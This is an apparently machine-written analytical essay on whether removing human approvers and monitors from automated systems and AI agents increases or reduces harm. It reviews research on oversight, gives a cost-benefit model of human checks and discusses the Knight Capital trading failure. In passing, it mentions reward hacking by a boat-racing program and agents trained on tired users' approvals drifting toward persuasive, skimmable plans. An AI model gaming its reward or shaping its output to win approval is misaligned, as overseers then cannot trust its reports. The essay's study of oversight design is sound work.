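# Whether Removing Human Intermediaries from Automated Systems Reduces or Increases Harm

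## The question and the claim that direct action raises harm

Some automated systems only give advice, as when a program scores a loan application and a bank officer decides whether to approve it. Others act on their own output, as when a car brakes before the driver has touched the pedal. A human intermediary is a person who carries out, approves or monitors an action between a system's output and its effect on the world. Researchers, regulators and engineers disagree about whether removing this person increases or reduces harm. The dispute now includes AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, often with access to a user's files, accounts and web browser.

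One can measure a system against four arrangements: a person alone, a person checking a machine, a machine with an automated check, and a machine alone. An automated check is a second system that reviews an action and can block it, in place of a person or alongside one. Suppose a company wants to clear out-of-date files from its shared drive. In the first arrangement, an employee decides which files nobody needs and deletes them herself. In the second, an agent lists the files and deletes nothing until she approves. In the third, the agent sends its list to a second program, which blocks the deletion of any file that lacks a backup, and no person reviews the list. In the fourth, the agent picks the files and deletes them without any check.

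"Removing the human" can mean different changes, depending on the starting point. If the company replaces an employee working alone with the agent working alone, it swaps one decision-maker for another. It avoids her mistakes but takes on the agent's, and it loses her knowledge that the folder called "old tests" holds the only copy of a client's results. If the employee was instead approving the agent's list, the agent picks the same files before and after, and the company loses only a filter. Total harm can then fall only if the filter was itself causing harm, by stopping good deletions, delaying them or adding mistakes. If the backup rule replaces her approval, a filter remains, which never tires but cannot tell a client's results from unimportant files. Even the step from deleting files by hand to approving a list removes a human intermediary in one sense, since a person no longer carries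 out the deletion.

A trial in which a program outperforms unaided doctors compares a machine alone with a person alone. It doesn't test whether a doctor who reviewed the program's output would catch some of its mistakes. A record of reviewers catching errors doesn't show whether the same reviewers would have made more errors doing the work themselves.

### Carrying out, approving, monitoring

The designer chooses what role a person plays in an automated system, and the machine's ability does not determine that choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press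 an emergency off-switch. The paper sketches how one agent, with the same model, tools, environment and request, would behave with a person in each role.

A human check is a point at which a person can stop or change a system's action before it takes effect. Approval always provides such a check, at least formally, but monitoring does so only if the action is slow enough, or the warning early enough, for the person to step in. For example, an employee who reads the deletion log on Friday cannot stop a deletion the agent made on Tuesday. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also distinguishes approval checkpoints from monitoring, batch review and oversight that itself uses AI.

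A check can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. Its catch rate is the share of harmful actions that it stops. A false block is a harmless or useful action that it stops or makes worse. For example, the employee takes some former customers' records off the deletion list, although the company had promised to erase them, and a thief finds them a year later. An override is a person's decision to depart from what a system recommends or does. It may be a catch or a false block, so a high override rate is not in itself a sign of good supervision.

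The literature repeatedly describes two weaknesses of human checkers. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its lack of an alert, despite other available evidence. The employee shows automation bias if she recognises the client's name on the list but approves anyway because the agent marked the folder obsolete. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests for permission. She shows fatigue if she reads the first thirty lists closely and approves the next three hundred with little scrutiny. Sending her fewer lists should reduce the fatigue but may not reduce the bias.

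### Directness of impact

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines directness of impact as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening. It is one of four characteristics the paper lists that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination. The others are underspecification (the system reaches a goal without being told how), goal-directedness (it behaves as though it were built to pursue some quantifiable objective) and long-term planning. For example, a person using a search engine for a literature review types queries, opens papers, follows references and writes up notes, while a more agentic system does all of this once it is given the topic.

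They say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, and that many factory robots are highly autonomous. But these robots work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so the authors deny that they have agency. This complicates any simple link between directness and danger, because a system can run for weeks without a person in the loop and still fall outside the class that worries them. The robot differs in how little its actions can affect beyond the intended result, and none of the four characteristics covers that directly.

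Chan and colleagues attribute the harms they describe to agency as a whole, and they do not argue that directness by itself raises harm, although readers could easily infer that from the paper's title. When they single out one characteristic of agency, it is usually not directness. Their discussion of slow, society-wide harm focuses on recommender systems trained to act over long horizons, which is a matter of planning. They connect reward hacking, in which a system exploits the way its makers score it, to goal-directedness. Their example is a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the course. The harm they discuss that is most closely related to directness is collective disempowerment, in which people hand over functions such as tax policy until they can no longer govern themselves or understand the decisions that bind them. That harm is serious,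 but it could occur even if every delegated decision were better than the one it replaced.

They also don't test the claim. They propose that later researchers develop metrics for agency to study when it causes or accompanies bad outcomes. They cite existing work that measures planning and goal-directedness, but none that measures directness. Directness may well be dangerous in combination with the other three and fairly harmless without them, as the factory robot suggests.

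### Reasons to expect more harm

The case for the claim therefore has to come from elsewhere, and it has several independent parts.

An approval step gives a person time to catch an error before it takes effect, which matters because a later review cannot unsend an email. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing beforehand cannot replace this check. People value agents for handling tasks whose steps nobody wrote down, so testers cannot list every possible sequence of actions, and thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost more than most deployers can afford. Somebody therefore has to judge the action while the system is running. This judgment is more valuable when the action is hard to reverse. An employee can recover a file from a drive that keeps deleted files for thirty days, but may not be able to recover a bank transfer.

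Speed increases the harm a mistake can do. A clerk who misunderstands which files to keep deletes a few dozen in a morning, and a colleague may notice. An agent with the same misunderstanding can empty the drive in minutes. Feng and colleagues point out that simple errors can also compound from step to step in longer tasks when no user intervenes. This speed is a reason to want a human check, but it also makes one impractical. The Singapore document states that once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of action, people cannot approve each one. Speed may therefore justify a cap on deletions per hour, which a program can enforce, as much as it justifies a human check.

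Replacing many clerks with one program also makes errors happen together. Suppose a hundred offices each run the clearing job, and each clerk has a one in a hundred chance of misreading the rule on what to keep. On average, one office loses its files. If the offices instead share a program that has a one in a hundred chance of containing the flaw, the average is the same, but either every office loses its files or none does. Sharing a program therefore does not raise average harm if all losses count equally. It raises the chance of a very large loss, which matters where damage grows faster than the number of cases or where the unharmed would have helped the harmed. Chan and colleagues give a milder real example, reporting that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States through decisions that each looked minor. However, an engineer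 who finds a flaw in a shared program can repair it everywhere at once, while a hundred clerks would have to be corrected separately.

People also hold knowledge that never reaches the machine, such as what the employee knew about the "old tests" folder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) says that besides fixing errors, people can contribute context, preferences, expertise and the ability to adapt when requirements change. It cites work on three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents with a person in the loop performed better than fully autonomous ones. However, better performance on a task is not the same as less harm. In the approach the paper describes, people also review and steer the agent throughout its work, so this is good evidence for keeping a collaborator but weaker evidence for keeping an approver who sees only a finished list. The tested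 agents were also less capable than those on sale in late 2026.

Finally, if nobody approved the deletion, the client may find nobody who will answer for it. Chan and colleagues call this worry a responsibility gap between engineers and the outcomes of their systems, but they reject the idea that responsibility vanishes, since the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring and can treat the people behind a machine in a similar way. Accountability affects the amount of harm indirectly, by giving the person who will have to answer a reason to take care. This is one motive behind laws that require a human decision-maker. It only works if that person has the time and the power to refuse, and an approver with four hundred lists a day may be blamed for harm they had no real chance to prevent.

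### Risk and ceded control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) generalize these concerns in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks to people arise. At the lowest of their five levels, a program only prints what the model produces. At the second, the model chooses between two branches of a program. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

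To reach the rule, they collected statements about agents from product material, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, derived fourteen values from them (accuracy, privacy, safety and so on), and reasoned about how each fares as the level rises. They find that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with the level, as do benefits for efficiency, assistiveness and relevance. The method is orderly and the reasoning is often persuasive, but they did not count harms at any level, so the abstract's phrase "our analysis reveals" overstates what the method can show.

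The scale also combines several changes. At higher levels, the model gets more choices, the developer fixes less of the program in advance, and the user gives less input. A person's approval is only one part of this. A system near the bottom that sends each benefit claim down one of two paths could reject thousands of people without anyone reviewing the decisions, while a multi-step agent much higher on the scale could wait for permission before every step. So even if risk rises along the scale, the missing human check may not be the cause.

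Their recommendation is narrower than the rule. They want developers to avoid systems that write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and they consider semi-autonomous systems a better trade-off, depending on the task and the nature of the human involvement. They cite as a warning a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a strong example of a human check that worked, but those people had a second, separate source of information. The employee approving the agent's list often has only the list.

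A second paper from the same year, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion but defines a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and runs without responsible human oversight. One of its twelve arguments cites a count of AI incidents in the press by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed above 600 from February 2023. The count does not separate incidents with a person in the loop from incidents without one, and use of AI grew enormously over the same months, so it is weak evidence on whether removing people raises harm.

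### The trouble with the human in the loop

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who both worked on the 2025 paper, returned to the subject in an August 2026 paper with Samir Passi. They still hold that human oversight of agents is critical, but their thesis is that a human in the loop is not a simple solution, because supervising wears down the abilities it requires.

According to this argument, the user of an agent has to do her own work and also supervise the agent by answering a stream of permission requests. To answer them properly, she would have to follow the agent's plan, its tools, its earlier actions and their likely consequences, but the agent produces all this faster than she can read, so she takes shortcuts. In research cited for the argument, experienced programmers treated an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it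 passed its tests. The user also gets less practice at the work itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, since the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare failures she must handle.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' approval. If a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, and the developer counts that as success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Over a long enough period, the employee's approvals in the file example above could therefore make the agent's proposals worse, contrary to the example's assumption that the agent picks the same files whether or not she is there to approve them.

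This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. The research on automation bias is old and broad. The evidence that using AI impairs thinking relies on self-reports from programmers and on early work that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, a task quite different from approving a deletion. The paper considers the objection that people will simply adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, so the load is different in kind. That seems right, but whether people can learn to handle the load is an empirical question that the reply doesn't settle.

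Despite these problems, the paper does not recommend removing the person. It recommends that developers reserve approval for actions that need judgement, have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and plant known errors in the agent's output to test whether reviewers still catch them. It also recommends that employers provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI. On the paper's account, the value of having a person check a machine depends on how many requests she gets, how long she has been reviewing and what she can see, and in the worst conditions it could be close to nothing.

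### The opposing claim

The opposing claim is that a human check can be worse than no check, because people bring errors, inconsistency, bias, delay and fatigue into any process they take part in. On this view, removing them can lower the total harm.

Some support for the view that removing people can reduce harm comes from writers who favour human control. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) concede that agents avoid the inconsistencies that mood, hunger and lack of sleep cause in people, but add that language models are highly inconsistent in their own way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends cooperation between people and AI systems where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing. But it also says that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, because some decisions come too fast and human bias and error can compound the risks. Feng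 and colleagues doubt that fully autonomous agents are worth their risks in most cases, but they describe an exception. When the information is too complex for the user to understand, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

Delay deserves more attention than it gets in these papers. Harm often continues while a system waits for permission. A security program that needs a manager's approval to disconnect an intruder may avoid every false alarm, but the intruder can copy the database while the program waits. A human reviewer can also give false reassurance. If a company relaxes its testing because an employee approves every list, and she approves them all without reading them, the company would be safer if it dropped her review and restored the testing.

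Adewumi and colleagues address a version of the claim which holds that people are a bottleneck and that removing them would speed up progress. They reply that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of value and their autonomy. Those are real losses, but they don't show that human involvement prevents more accidents than it causes. Adewumi and colleagues also argue that AI systems inherit bias and deception from human data and so need human oversight. This argument can support the other side, because a human overseer may share the bias she is there to catch.

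The opposing claim is strongest when it compares a person acting alone with a machine acting alone, because replacing the person also removes the person's mistakes. It is weaker when the person only approves the machine's actions. An approver's failures are mostly failures to stop something, and removing an approver who stops nothing saves time and money but doesn't prevent any of the machine's errors. Removing an approver lowers harm only if the approver's false blocks, harmful delays and misplaced reassurance together cause more harm than the approver prevents.

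### What the evidence would have to compare

Anecdotes can't settle whether removing people raises or reduces harm, because there are good examples of people preventing disasters and of people causing them. A fair test would run the same machine on the same cases and change only the person's role. The framework of Feng and colleagues suggests that this is feasible with agents, because a developer can keep the model, tools and task fixed while changing the user's role from collaborator to approver to observer.

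Studies should assign cases at random to agents with or without human checks. Organisations tend to remove checks first where the machine has done well or the stakes are low, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval as agents demonstrate reliability. This policy is sensible, but it biases the comparison. Records from such a workplace would show unsupervised agents causing little harm, even if supervision prevented a great deal of it elsewhere.

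*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) presents a method for comparing three of the four arrangements discussed here: people alone, people with a machine's recommendation, and the machine alone. It does not cover the automated check. The method includes the machine alone even though people make every final decision in the study, with the machine's recommendation provided in a random selection of cases. In the application to judges, replacing the judge with a risk score or a language model made the decisions less accurate. Accuracy is only part of harm, because a wrong release and a wrong detention harm different people in different ways.

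The trial should therefore measure total harm, which includes harmful actions that got through, useful actions that the check stopped or spoiled, and damage done during the wait, each weighted by how bad it was and whether anyone could undo it. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, can measure the reviewer's catch rate, but counting false blocks requires a separate look at what the reviewer refused. The trial also has to run long enough for approval fatigue to set in, because an afternoon with fresh volunteers will overstate how well the human check works. Very rare disasters may not turn up in any trial of affordable size, so evidence about them has to come from accident investigations and from estimates of how often each arrangement fails.

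## When a human check is worth having: a model with numbers

A short formula compares the benefits and drawbacks of a human check. Let p be the share of a machine's actions that are harmful, and H the average harm each of these does. A reviewer catches a share c of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks a share f of the harmless ones, with a loss of B for each wrongly blocked action. Every action also waits for her review, and the delay causes a loss of D per action.

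An action is harmful with probability p, and she then stops it with probability c and saves H. It is harmless with probability 1 − p, and she then blocks it with probability f at a cost of B. The delay applies either way. The value of the check per action is therefore

pcH − (1 − p)fB − D

and the check reduces total harm when this is above zero. Put differently, her catch rate has to exceed [(1 − p)fB + D] / pH. All the harms must be in one unit, which forces some awkward judgements, such as how many hours of delay are as bad as one lost file. The formula covers only the removal of a reviewer, not the replacement of someone who does the work herself.

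### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), and each harmful action does 1,000 units of harm. A human reviewer blocks 2% of harmless actions, which does 2 units of harm each time, and the delay from review does 0.05 units of harm per action. Over a million actions, the machine alone would do a million units of harm. The reviewer would add about 40,000 units through false blocks and 50,000 through delay, so she reduces total harm if she catches more than about 90 of the 1,000 harmful actions, or 9%.

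Suppose the developer improves the machine until only one action in ten thousand is harmful. The reviewer still causes almost as many false blocks and delays as before, so to be worth having she must still catch about 90 harmful actions in every million, out of only 100. At one in twenty thousand, even a perfect reviewer would do more harm than she prevented. If harmful actions become ten times rarer but also ten times worse, she again needs to catch only 9% of them.

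| Invented case | Harmful actions per million | Harm of each | Catches needed | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Ten times fewer harmful actions | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 90% |
| Ten times fewer, each ten times worse | 100 | 10,000 | 9 | 9% |

A low error rate is therefore not enough reason to drop a check. If a developer fixes the common, minor errors first, the remaining errors may be fewer but worse on average, and the threshold may hardly move. A company would also struggle to learn how bad the remaining errors are by watching the machine. If one action in ten thousand is harmful, the company would have about a 37% chance of seeing no harm in ten thousand actions.

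Everyday experience would also mislead the company. In the last row of the table, a reviewer who handles 500 actions a day sees about one harmful action every twenty working days and wrongly blocks about 200 harmless ones in that time. A manager who judged her by an ordinary month would notice only the wrongly blocked actions and might well remove her.

The catch rate, c, will probably fall as the machine improves, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. It also has to give more weight to worse errors. A reviewer who spots every misnamed file but misses a fraudulent bank transfer catches most of the errors but prevents little of the harm. Researchers have measured catch rates for people approving agents' commands, so c can be based on data.

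*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives a similar formula. It defines expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of that harm. In the notation above, this is p(1 − c)H. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm arises only from failures that the system carries out, so a reviewer's false blocks never count as harm, and they treat oversight as a separate expense. Because a reviewer in this model can add expense but can't increase harm, the assumptions settle much of the dispute in advance. The work is theoretical, and they leave estimating the quantities from data to later studies.

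### A reviewer behind an automated check

If an automated check already stops a share a of the harmful actions, the reviewer's benefit shrinks from pcH to p(1 − a)kH. The formula now uses k, her catch rate on the harmful actions that the automated check missed, instead of c, her average catch rate.

To continue the invented example, suppose an automated check stops 800 of the original machine's 1,000 harmful actions and blocks no harmless ones. A human reviewer adds about 90,000 units of harm, so to be worth having, a reviewer now has to catch about 90 of the remaining 200 harmful actions, or 45%. As the only check, Ana would catch 700 of the 1,000 and Ben would catch 300, so a company that hired for average skill would choose Ana. But she looks for the same warning signs as the automated check, and only 20 of her 700 are among the 200 that it misses, compared with 140 of Ben's 300. Ben prevents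 140,000 units of harm and is worth having, but Ana prevents only 20,000, so the company would be better off without her.

A person and a program that look at the same material often miss the same errors. If an agent describes a deletion misleadingly, the description may fool both of them. In the file-clearing example, a rule that blocks the deletion of any file without a backup would allow the deletion of a file whose backup is on a server that the company plans to wipe on Saturday. An employee who reads the lists carelessly but has heard about the planned wipe adds more protection than a careful one who only checks again that each file has a backup.

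Theoretical work on human-AI teams also finds that the benefit of pairing a person with an AI depends on how much their errors overlap. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on how correlated those errors can be if the pair is to be more accurate than its better member. When both are right 80% of the time, the correlation must be below 0.8, and the limit approaches zero as both approach perfect accuracy. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally meet its own conditions for complementing people across a range of forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting them to err differently from people had little effect.

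These results concern accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. A check that prevents a loss of 1,000 but causes several false blocks, each with a loss of 2, can lower accuracy and still reduce harm. The results therefore don't show that human checks on good machines are useless, but they suggest that a reviewer's independence becomes more important as the machine gets better. Reviewers may not notice when they lack that independence. The economist Alex Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. He suggested training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using.

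### Faults that outrun the reviewer

The formula treats each action separately, but a single fault can spoil thousands of actions in a row. The harm done before anyone stops the fault equals the number of actions per hour, times the hours it takes to notice and stop the fault, times the harm per action.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones for the market, still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made this function stop when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterwards. In July 2012 a technician installed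 new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server, the old function ran and, without the counter to stop it, kept sending out orders.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, at an average loss of about $115 each. Nobody could have approved each trade, and a reviewer shown one of them would probably have seen nothing wrong. If the loss built up evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute.

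People were monitoring the system. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the disabled function, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limits, and lagged when volume was high. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers misbehave like the eighth. Knight had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

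Srivastava and Sah use the case to illustrate how automation lets failures turn into harm. It is weaker evidence against removing human intermediaries than it looks, because the people who stepped in made the loss larger. The SEC found that a second technician's review of the installation could have averted the event. That check would have come before trading began, when there was time to look. During trading, Knight needed an automatic stop. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a program enforcing the limit might have halted the router almost at once. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

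### The price of vigilance

So far the model has treated the reviewer's attention as free. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this attention becomes more expensive as the machine improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it pays her for results. But when the machine is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread gets nearly the same results as a careful one.

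Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewer values the effort of reading one item properly at 50 cents, and that careful reading catches every error. If the machine errs on one item in a hundred, careful reading improves her result only that often, so a bonus for each correct item would have to be $50 to make reading worth her while. If the machine errs on one item in a thousand, the bonus would have to be $500, and she would collect it almost every time for work the machine had done.

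Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results and the reviewer doesn't mind financial risk, the expected payment needed to sustain her effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. The payment still grows without limit under cleverer schemes that depend only on accuracy, including random spot checks, although the minimum they prove for this wider class rises much more slowly.

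A human check therefore becomes less worthwhile as p falls, because there is less harm left to prevent and keeping the reviewer attentive costs more. According to a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research in Knowledge at Wharton, an organisation may rationally respond by limiting its use of AI, by running the machine alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable machine that keeps people alert. The last choice can make sense if the reviewer would stop paying attention with the better machine.

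Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in a small share of the items and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 2% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is $25, a reviewer who reads carefully earns an extra 50 cents per item on average, however good the machine is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the fakes. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement adds most improved joint performance but also increased mental load and lowered the share of tasks people completed. Such bonuses could also make people rely less on the AI when it was plainly better, which would raise the rate of false blocks.

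The theory assumes that a reviewer weighs only effort against pay. Professional pride or fear of blame could keep some people careful for less pay. Someone who approves her own agent's actions needs no bonus, because she bears much of the loss herself. But as p falls, she too gains less from reading and has less reason to do it.

Reviewers may lose skill as well as attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from the machine's failures and lose skill when it handles cases for them. As failures become rarer, people have to do a larger share of the cases themselves to stay able to work without the machine. For radiologists, the calculated share is more than nine cases in ten. The figure depends on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, but it suggests that a company could keep a reviewer competent only by giving up most of the labour the machine was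 meant to save.

### Sending only some cases to people

In the worked example, every action had the same chance of being harmful. If a program can estimate that chance for individual actions, the company can apply the formula to each one. With the original example's costs and a reviewer who catches half of harmful actions, review is worthwhile for any action with more than about a 1.8 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The rest can go ahead without review, so the reviewer sees fewer requests and a larger share of them are worth her time.

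*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies a simple version with two thresholds. The program decides the cases it scores as very likely or very unlikely, and people decide the rest. If the aim is to get the most answers right, review helps most where the program puts the chance at 50%, and widening the middle band adds cases where review helps less. This assumes accurate probabilities, a perfect reviewer and equally harmful mistakes. When some mistakes are far worse than others, people need to review a different range of scores. For example, a phone call to check a bank transfer can be justified even when the program puts the chance that the transfer is legitimate at 99%.

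An online fact-checking experiment supports the general approach. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an AI's estimate. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. When people saw a confident estimate, they were less accurate than the AI alone, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. Showing them the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

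The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol. People would still receive a substantial but much smaller share of the cases, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything would be negligible. They used the earlier human results and did not run a new experiment. The estimate is good evidence that ordinary reviewers may soon add little accuracy on tasks like this one. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because the test counted every wrong answer equally.

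Data from a working business show both the appeal of selective referral and its main weakness. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026), who work for the vendor Docyt, analysed 541,621 reviews of its AI system for categorising accounting entries. They trained a second program to predict when a bookkeeper would accept the system's answer. When this program sent people the 20% of transactions it rated least likely to be accepted, 92.5% of those transactions needed correcting. However, 29.1% of all the needed corrections were among the transactions it passed without review. Sorting by the AI system's own confidence raised that share to 36.3%.

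Those missed cases are another example of the blind-spot problem. If a program refers only its low-confidence cases to people, even a skilled reviewer can't catch the errors in the rest. A company could also send people a random sample of the high-confidence cases, which would at least let it estimate how many errors it is missing.

The same records contain a case of false blocks. Sinha and Pandey studied reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions, counting each reviewer-client pair separately. In 577 pairs, only 5.2% of the reviewer's corrections survived later review by someone else, compared with 99.2% in 1,211 other pairs. They grouped the pairs by survival rate, so a gap was inevitable, and they counted corrections that nobody re-examined as having survived. Even so, some quick and confident reviewers appear to have made the books less accurate.

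In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divide the work within each case between a person and an AI. They ask for the person's judgement only on aspects where it varies in ways the AI's assessment does not predict, and where that variation affects the outcome. A large gap between the person's scores and the AI's is not enough, because a program that always scores a point too high is easy to correct. In a test on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, human judgements on three of ten aspects predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as judgements on all ten. This result is probably optimistic, because the researchers used a language model to extract the judgements from finished reviews. The test also used the reviewers' own opinions as its target, not the quality of the papers.

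### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts accountability only if it changes p or c, but people harmed by a decision often want someone to explain it and put it right. Adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee that. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) recommends that organisations assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise to make intervention meaningful.

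The formula also leaves out the right to be heard. Someone who loses a disability benefit may reasonably object that nobody listened to her, even if the decision was correct and a hearing would have cost more than it saved. One could add an amount for this to H, but many people would say the state owes her a hearing whatever the formula's result. A hearing can also bring out facts missing from the file, which raises the catch rate.

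Finally, the formula assumes that p stays the same with or without the reviewer, although a company may relax its testing because she is there. If less testing doubled the original machine's share of harmful actions, the reviewer would have to catch about 55% of them, instead of 9%, before the company did better than it would with a carefully tested machine and no reviewer. Srivastava and Sah make the same assumption and acknowledge that it can fail, because companies may test highly automated systems more rigorously. A trial that keeps the machine fixed and varies only the person's role would miss this effect, which arises earlier, when the company decides how much testing to do.

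## Experiments and clinical trials in which people check a machine

In a typical experiment, participants look at a case, see a machine's answer and then give their own. Researchers compare their results with those of people working without the machine and, less often, with those of the machine alone. Participants can override any answer, so their results reflect both the machine errors they correct and the correct answers they wrongly override, although most studies report only the net effect on performance.

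### Pairs against the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results as different as house-price errors and diagnostic accuracy, they used Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. They classed a g of 0.23 as small and 0.46 as medium.

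On average, the human-AI pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the pairs beat both, by 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, the pairs fell short of it by 0.54.

One research team whose work the review covers ran the same design on several tasks, with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the hotel reviews, and 69% with the AI's help. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Compared with the AI alone, people added a net four errors per hundred hotel reviews and removed a net 17 per hundred bird identifications. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

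In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On tasks where the AI was better than the person, removing the person would therefore have improved the measured results on average. An employer could act on this only by knowing beforehand which of the two was better, whereas the review was done after the scores were known. The pair was also compared with the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to overstate how well the better partner performs alone.

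The experiments in that review are now old, and most of them tested systems that classify or predict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. This could mean that the losses were disappearing by the end of the period, or that the smaller group of studies gave a less precise estimate.

A newer synthesis by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) supports the second reading. It covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and its studies hardly overlap with the earlier set. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner, by 0.35, or by 0.20 once the researchers left out experiments with unusual results. The ranges of uncertainty around the old and new estimates overlap, so the larger loss is not evidence that pairs have become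 worse.

AI agents did almost all the work of this second review. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the numbers from 420. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI system, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it examined. These checks are reassuring but small, and the two systems may miss the same errors.

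Of the 451 experiments in the new review, only 54 also tested the AI alone. The other 397 can show that AI helps people, but not whether a human reviewer improves on the AI's own results, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to keep the reviewer. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the systems in it are presumably older than those on sale in late 2026. If AI has since moved further ahead of people on these tasks, the 2024 pattern suggests that giving a person the final say would now lower the scores more often.

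Pairs in the new review also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence. The newer finding rests on more studies, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The result is a good reason to run trials of divided work, and it fits the earlier suggestion that people should supply only the judgements a machine cannot predict.

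### Whether the experiments handicap people

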